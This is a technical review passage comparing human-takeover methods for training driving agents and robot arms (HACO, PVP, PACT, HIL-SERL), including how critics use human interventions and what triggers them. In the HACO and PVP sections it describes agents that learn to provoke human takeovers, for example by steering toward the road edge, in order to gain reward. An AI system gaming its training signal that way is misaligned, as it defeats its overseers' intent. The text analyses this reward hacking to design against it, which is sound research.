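Training reduces this term by raising the estimated value of the human's action and lowering that of the agent's action. The term's form comes from conservative Q-learning, with the human's action replacing the actions in the recorded data.

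The second part of the loss is the squared distance to a Bellman target without a reward, y = γQ(s′,a′), plus a bonus for varied behaviour. It applies to every action the agent or the human carried out. If the human's correction raises the value of a state, the steps that led there gain value too. The result is a proxy value, which ranks actions but does not predict a return.

Together, the two parts of the loss act like a reward for being taken over. Without the bonus for variety, the terms that involve the human's action add up to (Q − y)² − Q, which is smallest at Q = y + 0.5, so the induced reward for that step is 0.5. With gamma at 0.99, a takeover that never ended would be worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, while driving without help earns nothing. The agent's rejected action has no Bellman target because it never happened, so its value falls with every update.

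Li, Peng and Zhou describe the danger similarly. The critic evaluates the mixed behaviour of agent and human, so an agent can get a high value by making the human drive, for example by steering off the road whenever it is near the edge. To prevent this, HACO trains a second critic that predicts the future cost of takeovers, and the policy maximises the first critic's value minus the second's.

The cost of a takeover is

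cost = 1 − cos(angle between the agent's action and the human's)

where each action is a vector of steering and acceleration. If the agent chooses (0.6, 0.8) and the human (−0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.28 and the cost 0.72. Opposite actions cost 2. Only the first step of a takeover has a cost, since that is the moment at which the human objected.

The cosine makes the penalty for a takeover small when the agent's and the human's actions agree. People react late, so the agent may already be steering back to safety when the human takes over, and a simpler design with a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover would punish it for doing so. However, the cosine ignores the strength of an action, so an agent that brakes far too gently receives no penalty if the human brakes hard in the same direction.

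Li, Peng and Zhou tested HACO in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. They trained it on 50 scenes and tested it on 50 others. The supervisor had a steering wheel and pedals. The success rate is the share of test episodes in which the car reaches its destination without human help.

| Version of HACO | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.83 |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | 0.397 |
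| Fixed cost of 1 per takeover | 0 |
| No takeover cost | 0 |

Without the second critic, the car drove straight for the edge of the road. With the fixed cost, it never left the starting point. Each ablation was run only once, but both failed as the argument predicts. Each of the three runs of the full method took 30,000 steps, about 8,300 of them by the human, and roughly 50 minutes. SAC, trained on the simulator's reward with a penalty for crashes, reached 0.82 after a million steps and crashed about 2,760 times during training, compared with 30 for HACO.

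The trained cars drove cautiously and often gave way at junctions. Li, Peng and Zhou attribute this to the supervisors, who usually slowed down to get out of danger. The critic had learned their emergency driving as if it were their normal driving.

### Proxy Value Propagation: labels of +1 and −1

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, a paper that dates from the NeurIPS conference of 2023, give the critic fixed targets. All three authors of HACO took part in this work. In Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), the loss for each step of a takeover is

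(Q(s, human's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, agent's action) + 1)²

A temporal-difference term, (Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,a′))², applies to every recorded step and also uses no reward. PVP needs few changes to an existing algorithm. Peng and colleagues added it to TD3 for driving and to DQN for a grid world with a short list of actions.

Multiplying out the squares shows how PVP relates to HACO and conservative Q-learning. With Q_h for the human's action and Q_n for the agent's, the loss equals

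2(Q_n − Q_h) + Q_h² + Q_n² + 2

The first term is twice HACO's. The constant has no effect on training, so the only real difference is the squares, which keep the values from growing without limit. The loss terms for the human's action are now (Q − 1)² + (Q − y)², and their sum is smallest when Q is halfway between the label and the Bellman target, at (1 + y)/2. The human's action in an endless takeover would have a value of 1 / (2 − 0.99) ≈ 0.99, compared with 50 under HACO's loss. The rejected action's value settles at −1.

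When Peng and colleagues put the conservative loss into PVP, the values became much larger, and it was harder to tell the human's actions from the agent's. They argue that an unbounded loss also makes the policy copy extreme actions. Their HACO results are consistent with this, since HACO never reached the destination with a gamepad, where people tend to push the stick to its limit.

PVP also keeps human and agent data in separate buffers and draws half of each training batch from each. This keeps human data well represented as the agent improves and takeovers become rarer, which matters because late takeovers tend to show critical situations. With a single buffer, the car sometimes failed to learn to pull away from a standstill, a brief but essential skill, even after several demonstrations, because so few of the recorded steps showed it.

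### Why PVP labels values instead of rewards

Peng and colleagues object to giving the human's action a reward of +1 and the agent's a reward of −1 and then training a critic in the usual way. A Bellman target needs the state that followed the action, but the agent's rejected action was never carried out. Finding out what state would have followed could mean driving the car into the hazard that the human had just avoided.

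That leaves only the reward of +1 for the human's steps, so the agent learns to provoke takeovers. With gamma at 0.99, a 50-step takeover would be worth about 39.5, while a perfect drive with no takeover would be worth 0. In preliminary experiments with this reward, the policy learned nothing useful however much the human intervened, because it kept misbehaving so that the human would take control. A value label avoids the first problem, because training can move the critic's Q(s, agent's action) towards −1 without data on what would have happened next.

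HACO's second critic appears to have the same problem. Its published formula assigns the cost to the agent's rejected action, but the recorded next state resulted from the human's action.

More recent work by Teegavarapu and colleagues supports the second objection. They added a bonus for takeover steps to the ordinary task reward in simulated robot tasks, and with a single critic, success fell as the bonus grew. On a small grid, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited, including those where it was failing before the human stepped in, and the agent got stuck. The problem disappeared when they kept the bonus out of the Bellman targets, so a reward for takeovers can work if it doesn't reach earlier steps.

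PVP does not fully meet that condition. Its label raises the value of the state in which the human took over, and the temporal-difference term passes part of that value back to the steps before. The induced reward for a human step is (1 − y)/2, which is 0.5 when the next state has a value of 0 and shrinks towards 0 as that value approaches 1. A long takeover is therefore worth little more than a short one, which weakens the incentive to provoke takeovers. The label of −1 also lowers the value of the action that triggered the takeover, but the takeover can still raise the values of the steps that led to it.

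### Driving with PVP

In the main MetaDrive experiment, the supervisors used a keyboard. Intervention weighted regression (IWR) is an imitation method that gives extra weight to the human's corrections.

| Method | Human steps | All steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 0.857 |
| PVP with the simulator's reward added | 12,800 | 40,000 | 0.755 |
| PVP without the temporal-difference term | 13,500 | 40,500 | 0.220 |
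| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 0.465 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 0.139 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 0.045 |
| SAC, trained on the reward | none | 1 million | 0.82 |
| TD3, trained on the reward | none | 1 million | 0.70 |

The fall from 0.857 to 0.220 is the best evidence that propagation matters. Without the temporal-difference term, the critic learns only from states where the human took over, and its estimates for all other states are guesses.

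PVP also made training much safer. There were about 77 crashes in training, compared with 1,740 for TD3. But the trained PVP car crashed 0.90 times per test episode, nearly twice as often as TD3's at 0.47. The safety of the training came mostly from the supervisor. Peng and colleagues prove that the expected discounted number of undesired actions during training is at most

(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

where κ is the rate at which undesired actions get past the supervisor, ε the rate at which the supervisor's own actions are undesired, and ψ the share of steps with the human in control. The accuracy of the critic doesn't appear in this bound, which also doesn't cover the agent once it drives alone.

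HACO's 0.139 is far below the 0.83 that Li, Peng and Zhou had reported on the same benchmark. The control device accounts for some of the gap, since HACO reached 0.355 in the new experiments when the supervisor used a steering wheel. The new runs also used training batches of 128 instead of 1,024 and a temperature of 1 instead of 10 in the conservative loss. If we compare the wheel results originally published for each method, HACO is slightly ahead, with 0.83 from 8,300 human steps against PVP's 0.808 from 10,300. The human supervisors differed too, so this doesn't establish that HACO is better, but PVP's large lead in the table probably comes more from how HACO was rerun than from the difference between the two losses.

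The results call for further caution because Peng and colleagues tested every saved version of each agent and reported the best one. This inflates the result for the same reason that taking the maximum over noisy value estimates does, and inflates it more for methods whose performance fluctuates. Five college students served as supervisors in the human experiments, which Peng and colleagues repeated only a few times, and the results for HACO, IWR and the ablations have no standard deviations.

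Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Tianjin University have since run PVP independently. In *From Learning to Mastery*, they measured a success rate of 0.80 in MetaDrive over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 and 15,700 human steps out of 50,000. This is close enough to the original result to suggest that PVP works, regardless of how large its lead over HACO is. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports a success rate of 0.81, but several of its figures match the Tianjin ones exactly, so it is probably not a separate replication.

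The critic in the Tianjin group's own variant predicts a distribution of proxy values instead of a single number. The variant reached 0.83, which differs from PVP's result by less than the margin of error. The group also trained it on a real vehicle on campus roads. After 80,000 steps, or a little over two hours of driving, the vehicle could complete its training route without a takeover. The group did not try any other method on the vehicle.

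Most of PVP's ablations come from CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, where the agent saw a bird's-eye image of the road. Training and testing took place in the same town, and HACO ran for 24,000 steps.

| Version | Human steps | Route completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 6,600 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Simulator's reward added | 4,400 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Without the agent's own data | 4,200 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
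| Without balanced buffers | 2,800 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Conservative loss instead of ±1 labels | 8,000 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Random variation in the agent's actions | 12,300 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| HACO | 4,800 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The largest drop came from making the agent's actions partly random, which has little to do with how the critic uses takeovers. The car swerved so often that supervisors couldn't respond in time, and they had to drive almost twice as many steps. HACO also uses a random policy, but removing the randomness lowered its success rate to 0.20. The version with the conservative loss is the closest test of the squared terms in PVP's formula, because it kept the other parts of PVP. Its result supports bounded labels, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because each row reports one run and the amount of human driving differs between rows.

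### What a proxy value leaves out

The corridor shows how far a proxy value can be from a return. Suppose the agent usually steps forward but tries to wait in square 3, and the human takes over and steps forward there. With the two parts of PVP's loss weighted equally and all values starting at zero, stepping forward settles at these values:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
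| True return | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Proxy value | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 |

In square 3, the critic ranks the actions correctly, with 0.5 for stepping forward and −1 for waiting. The proxy values are misleading for comparing squares, because the highest is in the square where the agent needed correcting and the lowest is next to the exit, where nobody had to intervene.

This could affect the policy as well as the forecast. If square 2 also had a side door to a second route that the agent always handled well, PVP would have no label to raise the value of that route. The critic would value the route with the takeover at 0.45 and the second route at 0, so it would favour the one with the takeover. Peng and colleagues regard steps without a takeover as approved by the human, but their loss has no term for that approval, while EIL's does. In real training, takeovers happen in many places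 and the network generalises between them, so the pattern would be less pronounced.

A proxy value also doesn't show how serious a mistake was. The labels differ by 2 whether the car was drifting slightly or about to hit a lorry. The distributional critic doesn't solve this, because its spread describes variation in proxy values, not the probability of a crash. We also can't check a proxy value for overestimation by comparing it with the observed return, because it isn't meant to predict return.

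The missing scale may explain why adding the simulator's reward made PVP worse in both simulators. A reward of only 0.5 per step adds up to a value of 50 when gamma is 0.99. In a state with a Bellman target of 50, a takeover that labels the human's action +1 would pull that action's value down to 25.5, while unlabelled actions could stay near 50. Peng and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the reward didn't match what the supervisors wanted.

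## Lowering the critic's target where the human disagreed

PACT, a method for training robot arms, has a critic that predicts the discounted reward for finishing the task, and it uses human takeovers to lower that prediction where it is probably too high. PVP's critic, by contrast, doesn't predict a return, and adding a real reward to it made the results worse. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, built PACT on an existing system, HIL-SERL, and changed only how takeovers are used in training.

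### How a rescue rewards the mistake

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIL-SERL, in which a person watches the robot train and can take control at any moment with a 3D mouse. A classifier on the camera images gives a reward only when the task is complete. One buffer starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and also receives the steps where the human takes over. A second buffer stores every step from training, both the human's and the robot's. Each training batch draws half its data from each buffer, and the critic uses the same kind of Bellman target for every step. Unlike PVP, HIL-SERL does not use the fact that the human disagreed with the robot.

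In its designers' own experiments, HIL-SERL reached 100% success on tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt, mostly within one to two and a half hours of training. Imitation learning from a similar amount of human data averaged 49.7%.

PACT addresses a fault that appears when a human rescues an episode. Suppose the robot drags a peg off course, and the human takes over and inserts it. Because the episode ends in success, the Bellman backups can carry the final reward back through the rescue to the mistakes that made it necessary. Liu and colleagues argue that the critic then overrates those mistakes and the actor learns to repeat them. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robots that start from large pretrained models. Luo, Xu and colleagues had already advised operators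 against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these cause overestimation, especially early in training.

In theory, the credit should stop at the takeover. If s_h is the state in which the human takes over, the Bellman target for the robot's last step before it is

y = r + γQ(s_h, π(s_h))

where π(s_h) is the action the policy would take there. The human's action doesn't appear, so an exact critic would give the robot no credit for a rescue it could not carry out itself. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) makes a similar point about Q-learning, which is indifferent to who chose the recorded actions. But according to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), this holds only under conditions on exploration, and a short training run on a real robot is unlikely to meet them. In s_h, the buffer contains the human's action but not the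 robot's, which never happened. The critic has to extrapolate the value of the robot's action, and the nearest evidence is a human action that led to success.

*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) argues, by contrast, that HIL-SERL learns too little from the human's successes, because its Bellman target follows the policy instead of the human. Wang and Wang train their critic on the recorded return of each episode, including the human's steps. With their method, a robot learned to insert a USB plug with 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. They also changed how the actor learns and have not yet tested the two changes separately, so the result doesn't show that recorded returns make better targets. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that recorded returns also give the mistakes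 before a human's rescue full credit for the success that followed.

### Finding the faulty steps

PACT first has to identify which steps led to the takeover. Liu and colleagues train a small network on 20 demonstrations to estimate the task's progress on a scale from 0 to 1. Its inputs are the changes in the camera images and in the arm's position since the episode began. Step t of a demonstration with T steps is labeled t/T, on the assumption that the demonstrator advances steadily. A second loss term, with a tenth of the first's weight, trains the estimates for the last 10% of each demonstration towards the discounted return.

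After an episode with a takeover, the program looks for a point from which estimated progress falls by more than 0.045 within four steps. The faulty segment starts there. It ends when progress begins to rise for three steps in a row or, if that doesn't happen, at the last step before the takeover.

For example, suppose the progress estimates for steps 1 to 6 are 0.50, 0.52, 0.51, 0.49, 0.47 and 0.46, and the human takes over at step 7. Progress falls by at most 0.03 in the four steps after step 1, which is too little, but it falls by 0.05 in the three steps after step 2. So the faulty segment runs from step 2 to step 6.

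Liu and colleagues checked the flagged segments by measuring the arm's movement. In these segments, its direction differed from the nearest demonstration's by an average of 64 to 83 degrees, depending on the task, compared with 39 to 55 degrees elsewhere. Movement in flagged segments was also less direct, although the difference was tiny on the easiest task. The flagged steps therefore look unlike the demonstrations, but neither measure uses the operator's judgement of which steps were wrong.

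Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the progress model learns from few demonstrations and that tasks with repeated or backward movements can mislead it. A robot that correctly backs out of a hole to try again may seem to be losing progress, and the critic then learns from the wrong correction. The detector also looks for a drop in progress, but Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often step in because progress has stalled. A robot that hovers in one place may never show the 0.045 drop that the detector requires. PACT's published settings include a "fallback window" of five steps, presumably for takeovers with no detectable drop.

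### The corrected target

At the first step of a takeover, the program saves a preference pair of the human's action and an action newly sampled from the policy in the same state. It saves only one pair per takeover so that a long takeover doesn't count many times. Because the policy's action is newly sampled, it may differ from the movement that made the human step in.

The program then measures how strongly the critic contradicts the human's choice:

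A = max(Q(s_h, policy's action) − Q(s_h, human's action), 0)

Liu and colleagues call A the counterfactual advantage. Each Q-value is the lower of two target-network estimates, and training treats A as a fixed number. If the critic already rates the human's action at least as highly as the policy's, A is 0 and the target doesn't change.

Otherwise, PACT lowers the Bellman target of every step in the faulty segment. If the segment runs from step t_a to step t_r, the weight and the corrected target for step t are

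ω(t) = exp(−β(t_r − t)/(t_r − t_a))

corrected target = r + γQ(s′,a′) − ω(t)A

The weight is 1 at the end of the segment and smaller at earlier steps, because those may have been harmless exploration. The number β, which is 3 in the experiments, sets how quickly the weight falls.

Suppose the target critic values the policy's action at 0.7 and the human's action at 0.5, so A is 0.2. The third column of the table shows how much PACT subtracts from the target at three steps of the example segment. The last column shows how far the critic's value eventually falls if A stays at 0.2, gamma is 0.98 (as in the experiments), and the policy would still make the same moves.

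| Step | Weight | Direct correction | Eventual fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.35 |
| 4 (middle) | 0.223 | 0.045 | 0.33 |
| 6 (end) | 1 | 0.200 | 0.20 |

The last two columns differ because subtracting a number from a Bellman target is the same as subtracting it from the reward. The correction therefore passes back to earlier steps, as the changed reward did in the corridor. The first step should receive the smallest correction but gets the largest. In practice the effect may be smaller, because each target uses the action that the current policy would take next. Once the policy stops repeating the mistake, the lowered values no longer pass back to earlier steps.

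PACT's penalty also differs from an ordinary reward change because it lasts only while the critic misranks the pair. When A reaches 0, the flagged steps return to their standard targets, and their values can rise again.

At step 6, PACT removes some of the rescue's credit by lowering the target from 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.686 to 0.486. Using the human's action instead of the policy's would have given almost the same target, 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49, so the correction at this step roughly replaces the value of the policy's action with that of the human's. But the human action's value of 0.5 may itself come entirely from the rescue. If the human finishes the task in 35 steps, the return from the takeover is 0.98³⁴, or about 0.50.

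Clipping at zero causes a related problem. PACT makes a correction only when the critic values the policy's action above the human's, so it misses mistakes that the critic overvalues but still ranks below the human's action. If the critic valued the human's action at 0.8 and the policy's at 0.7, PACT would make no correction, even if the robot was certain to fail without help and its action was therefore worth 0.

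### The ranking at the takeover itself

Lowering the targets for steps 2 to 6 does not directly fix the ranking that triggered the change, because the misranked actions belong to the state at step 7. Training treats A as a fixed number, so it doesn't push the two Q-values apart. If the critic stored its values in a table, the Q-value of the policy's action at the takeover could stay at 0.7 indefinitely.

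A neural network may generalize the correction across steps. The states at steps 6 and 7 are probably similar, as are the policy's actions, so lowering the value of one action is likely to lower the other. It could also lower the value of the human's action if the network doesn't distinguish it well from the policy's. Later experience can also help if the robot tries its own action in a similar state and fails. Liu and colleagues don't report how A changes during training or how often the trained critic ranks the human's action higher. PVP avoids this uncertainty by including the rejected action's value in the loss.

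At the takeover state, PACT relies more on a separate loss for the policy. If m is the policy's mean action, with each component between −1 and 1, the loss for a preference pair is

|m − human's action|² + 1 / (|m − policy's saved action|² + ε)

The first term pulls the policy towards the human's action, and the second pushes it away from the rejected one. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. PACT adds this loss to the usual actor loss with a weight of 0.2.

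Liu and colleagues use the mean action because a loss based on log-probabilities, like that of contrastive preference learning, can become unstable as the policy becomes less random. They prove that the gradient of such a loss can grow in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the spread of the policy's actions before they are squeezed into the allowed range. The gradient of PACT's loss is bounded by 4 + 4/ε² for each component of the action, regardless of σ, although this bound is large when ε is small.

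The second term can also push the policy past the human's action. For example, suppose an action has one component, and the human chose 0 where the policy had chosen −0.5. With a very small ε, the loss is lowest when the policy chooses about 0.65. The critic's part of the actor loss can counteract this, but only if the critic's values near the human's action are accurate.

### Five tasks on a real robot

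Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks, using the same robot arm and 20 demonstrations per task. Each table cell gives HIL-SERL's result first and PACT's second. "Human steps" is the share of the robot's steps during training that a human controlled.

| Task | Success (%) | Human steps (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85.0 → 95.0 | 43.6 → 19.1 | 23.2 → 21.4 |
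| Insert a block into a board | 73.0 → 90.0 | 45.3 → 32.5 | 51.8 → 30.3 |
| Pick up a banana | 67.0 → 95.0 | 35.8 → 26.1 | 75.0 → 46.6 |
| Move an eggplant to a plate | 55.0 → 70.0 | 54.9 → 36.6 | 110.8 → 94.5 |
| Move a part from one peg to another | 10.0 → 62.5 | 56.0 → 47.2 | 142.6 → 122.1 |
| Average | 58.0 → 82.5 | 47.1 → 32.3 | 80.7 → 63.0 |

PACT did better on every task and every measure. The peg task accounts for 43% of the gain in average success, but without it the average still rises from 70% to 87.5%. Liu and colleagues give no standard deviations for these results, so it is hard to tell how much they would vary between training runs.

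The size of the gain also depends on how well HIL-SERL performed. Its success rate averaged 58% in Liu and colleagues' experiments, against 100% in its designers' own. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested it on five other tasks with their own robot and measured success rates between 0% and 17%. Differences in tasks and training time could explain much of this variation, since HIL-SERL still reached 100% in Wang and Wang's experiments when it had several hours to train. How people intervene may also matter. Humans controlled nearly half of the steps in Liu and colleagues' HIL-SERL runs. If they did so in long takeovers that ended in success, which HIL-SERL's designers warn against, PACT had more overestimation to remove than it would have had with short corrections.

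To separate the parts of PACT, Liu and colleagues removed each in turn on the block-insertion task and measured the result after 30 minutes.

| Version | Success (%) | Human steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full PACT | 90 | 32.5 |
| Without the critic correction | 60 | 41.3 |
| Without the policy loss | 80 | 45.0 |

The critic correction contributes more to success, while the policy loss does more to reduce the need for human help. This is the best evidence that correcting the critic matters, but it comes from the one task where HIL-SERL's overestimation was largest. The test also removes the progress model and the counterfactual advantage together, so it can't show whether basing the penalty on the critic's disagreement with the human works better than applying a fixed penalty to the same steps.

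### Did the values become more accurate?

Liu and colleagues also measured the critic's error on flagged segments by subtracting the recorded return from the critic's estimate. They used successful episodes that contained a takeover.

| Task | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Toaster handle | +0.029 | −0.042 |
| Block | +0.114 | −0.061 |
| Banana | +0.019 | −0.107 |
| Eggplant | +0.054 | −0.146 |
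| Pegs | +0.060 | −0.152 |

PACT clearly lowers the value estimates, but they are closer to the recorded return than HIL-SERL's only on the block task. On the other four tasks, taken at face value, HIL-SERL slightly overestimates the return and PACT underestimates it by more. The average size of the gap across all five tasks rises from 0.055 with HIL-SERL to 0.102 with PACT.

The recorded return is a poor standard for this comparison, however, because it includes the human's rescue, while the critic is supposed to predict what happens when the policy acts alone. Wang and Wang say that recorded returns describe the mixture of robot and human, which suits their method but not this test. Suppose the recorded return is 0.49, and the policy alone would finish just as quickly in half of its attempts. The true value is then about 0.25. A critic that predicts 0.35 is 0.14 too low when measured against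 the recorded return, but about 0.1 too high against the true value. If the policy would succeed nine times in ten, the true value is 0.44, and the same prediction is 0.09 too low.

Using only successful episodes further raises the return that the critic's estimates are compared with, since it leaves out attempts that failed from similar states. An accurate critic could therefore easily show a negative error. HIL-SERL's positive errors are fairly good evidence of overestimation, because its estimates exceed even a return that includes the human's help. They are not conclusive, since a skilled policy might recover faster than the human did and earn a higher return.

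Some real underestimation is also plausible. In the example segment, where the human finishes in 35 steps, the uncorrected values average 0.19 above the recorded return. If the correction passes fully back to earlier steps, they average 0.12 below it. The values at the start of the segment fall furthest, although the takeover gives the least evidence about those steps. Liu and colleagues' curves show lower values throughout the episode, as expected if the correction spreads beyond the flagged steps.

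A better test would be to restart the robot from states in the flagged segments, repeat the recorded action, let the policy continue without help, and average the returns. This is laborious on a real robot but easy in simulation, though Liu and colleagues did not test PACT in simulation. They describe the counterfactual advantage as a directional correction, better suited to reducing systematic overestimation than to setting precise values, and the measurements support that description.

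### Fixed penalties and values learned from human success

Several other methods reduce the credit for mistakes without using the critic. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of the last step before a takeover and smaller penalties from the steps before that, which requires no progress model. They apply the penalties only to the first few takeovers in an episode so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success. In their experiments, the penalties made training substantially more efficient, although directly imitating the human's corrections mattered more. *RAPID* (2026) uses an even simpler rule, with a penalty of 10 on the robot's last action before a takeover and a reward of 10 for success.

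A fixed penalty works even when the critic already ranks the human's action higher, a case in which PACT does nothing. But the penalty doesn't shrink as the critic improves, and it is the same for a slight hesitation as for a serious error. Someone also has to choose the right moment to apply it. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, places its penalty during the takeover, when the operator stops fumbling and starts to make progress, so the fumbling counts as part of the failure instead of the recovery.

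Fang and colleagues withhold credit instead of subtracting it. In an episode with human takeovers, only the robot's steps after the last takeover count as leading to success or failure. The critic therefore never learns that a mistake led to success just because a human repaired it, but it also learns nothing about the chance of success from the robot's earlier steps. Their full method raised success rates on three two-armed tasks from 36% to 92%, from 44% to 88%, and from 12% to 38%. They did not test the credit rule separately from their other changes.

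Luo, Wang and colleagues object to PACT more directly, noting that a critic can rank the human's action above the robot's and still undervalue both. Their method, ReF-HIL, learns a separate value estimate from successful human experience and uses it as a floor for the main critic. Training raises the critic's value for a human-like action if it is below the floor and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A second loss trains the ranking directly by lowering the values of up to ten robot actions before each takeover relative to a human-like action in the same state. Operators can also mark states from which the task can no longer be completed, and the critic learns that these lead only to further penalties.

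This floor addresses underestimated values, whereas PACT corrects overestimated ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues examined one successful cable-routing attempt that the robot had completed alone, so its return included no rescue. After about five minutes of training, a critic without the human reference values greatly underestimated the early steps. Its average distance from the recorded return was 0.648, versus 0.136 for the full method. Removing both the reference values and the ranking loss cut final success on that task from 95% to 46.7%. On long tasks with a single reward at the end, a critic can therefore undervalue good early steps while overvaluing mistakes just before a rescue. PACT's correction addresses only the second error because it can only lower the critic's targets.

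## What people's interventions reveal about value

Every method that trains a critic on human takeovers relies on assumptions about the people taking over. HACO and PVP lower the value of the action the agent was about to take and raise the value of the human's action. This makes sense only if people step in because of the agent's current action and their own action is better. Imitating the human's action also requires that action to be close to the best one available. Recent studies of recorded interventions cast doubt on all three assumptions, to different degrees.

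### What prompts a takeover

In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, eight people with experience of remote control supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled roughly 40,000 of them. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference agent and used its critic to score the recorded states and actions.

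The ratio of the value of the robot's action to the value of the reference agent's choice in the same state was nearly the same whether or not a person intervened, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions. Progress, the change in V over the last few steps, was a better predictor of interventions, because people tended to take over after V had plateaued or fallen.

Discounting helps to explain this. With a reward of 1 for success and gamma at 0.99, an action that wastes one step lowers the action value by only 1%, which is easily lost among the critic's errors. A robot that hovers for nine steps makes nine such mistakes, while a good policy would have raised V by 9.5% in the same time. If the steps carry no reward and nothing is random,

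V(now) − V(k steps ago) = sum of the k advantages + (1 − γ) × sum of the k values reached

The second term is how much value grows as the goal gets closer. Low progress therefore means large accumulated regret, which predicted how people compared clips in Knox and colleagues' delivery task. On this reading, a person who takes over is judging a stretch of behaviour, and blaming the last action for the takeover is as arbitrary as blaming one step of a rejected clip.

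Teegavarapu and colleagues used the finding to build a simulated supervisor, which is useful because testing algorithms on people is slow. The supervisor intervenes with a fixed probability if V(now) − V(k steps ago) is below a threshold, and with a lower probability otherwise. The best fit to the human data was k = 9 with a threshold of −0.158, which is a clear loss of value rather than a plateau. For example, a fall in V from 0.5 to 0.342 means the robot is about 38 steps further from the goal, as might happen if it drops the object.

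The table shows how well three rules predicted interventions in data that the researchers had held back.

| Rule | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Low recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Low value of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Progress is the best predictor of interventions, but more than four in five of its alarms are false, and the current action still has some predictive value. Participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do so, the instructions partly explain why progress was the best predictor.

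The simulated supervisor was better than one that judged single actions at predicting which algorithms work. It ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real supervisors did, while the other produced a different order. The human ranking comes from four people and two tasks.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses records of 120 people who had freer instructions. They watched a real robot arm place blocks in holes and could push it onto a better path whenever they saw fit. A network that received seven features of the robot's motion predicted the timing of corrections better than one that received only a measure of the path's efficiency. No single feature was decisive, and removing the distance to the goal improved most of the predictions, so people don't seem to track closeness to the goal itself. The comparison between the networks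 shows that people respond to more than efficiency. It doesn't test the researchers' conclusion that the decision to intervene depends on the history of the motion as well as its current state, because both networks received the whole history.

### Acting on what the robot is expected to do

A supervisor usually can't see the action that a robot is about to take. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore assume that people compare their own action with what they expect the robot to do:

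P(takeover) = Φ( [Q(s, human's action) − expected Q(s, robot's action) − c] / σ )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, c is the effort of intervening, and σ is the amount of noise in the decision. The expected value averages over the actions the person thinks the robot might take.

In square 3 of the corridor, stepping forward is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 0.81. Let c and σ both be 0.05. A person who thinks there is an 80% chance the robot will wait expects a value of 0.828 from its action, and takes over 67% of the time. A person who thinks there is an 80% chance it will step forward expects 0.882, and takes over 26% of the time. The action the robot was actually about to take does not affect either takeover rate.

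If this model is right, some takeovers replace an action as good as the human's, and a critic trained on them wrongly learns to rank the human's action higher. The absence of a takeover is also weaker evidence than EIL assumes. It means the expected gain wasn't worth the effort, so the robot's action could be worse than the human's by as much as c, or by more if the person expected the robot to do better than it did.

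MILE fits one network to the policy and another to the person's expectations. It needs no critic, because it replaces differences in Q-values with differences in log-probabilities, much as contrastive preference learning does. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model on ten people who supervised a real robot arm and intervened 30–40% of the time. It predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural classifier or a baseline that always predicted no intervention. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge its main weaknesses, which are that it considers only the current state and assumes that people's expectations of the robot are accurate.

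Expectations matter, but not always in the direction that MILE implies. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the block-placing task with 60 people. Half supervised a robot that would have succeeded in 75% of trials without help, and half supervised one that would have succeeded in 25%. The participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it followed fixed plans.

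| | Robot that usually succeeds | Robot that usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Successful plans that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Failing plans that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Share of the path left at the correction (efficient motion) | 14% | 5% |

In MILE, low expectations of the robot make a takeover more likely. Here, though, people intervened later on the worse robot and missed more of its failures. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. The effort of intervening may also have played a part, since the worse robot needed correcting in three out of four trials.

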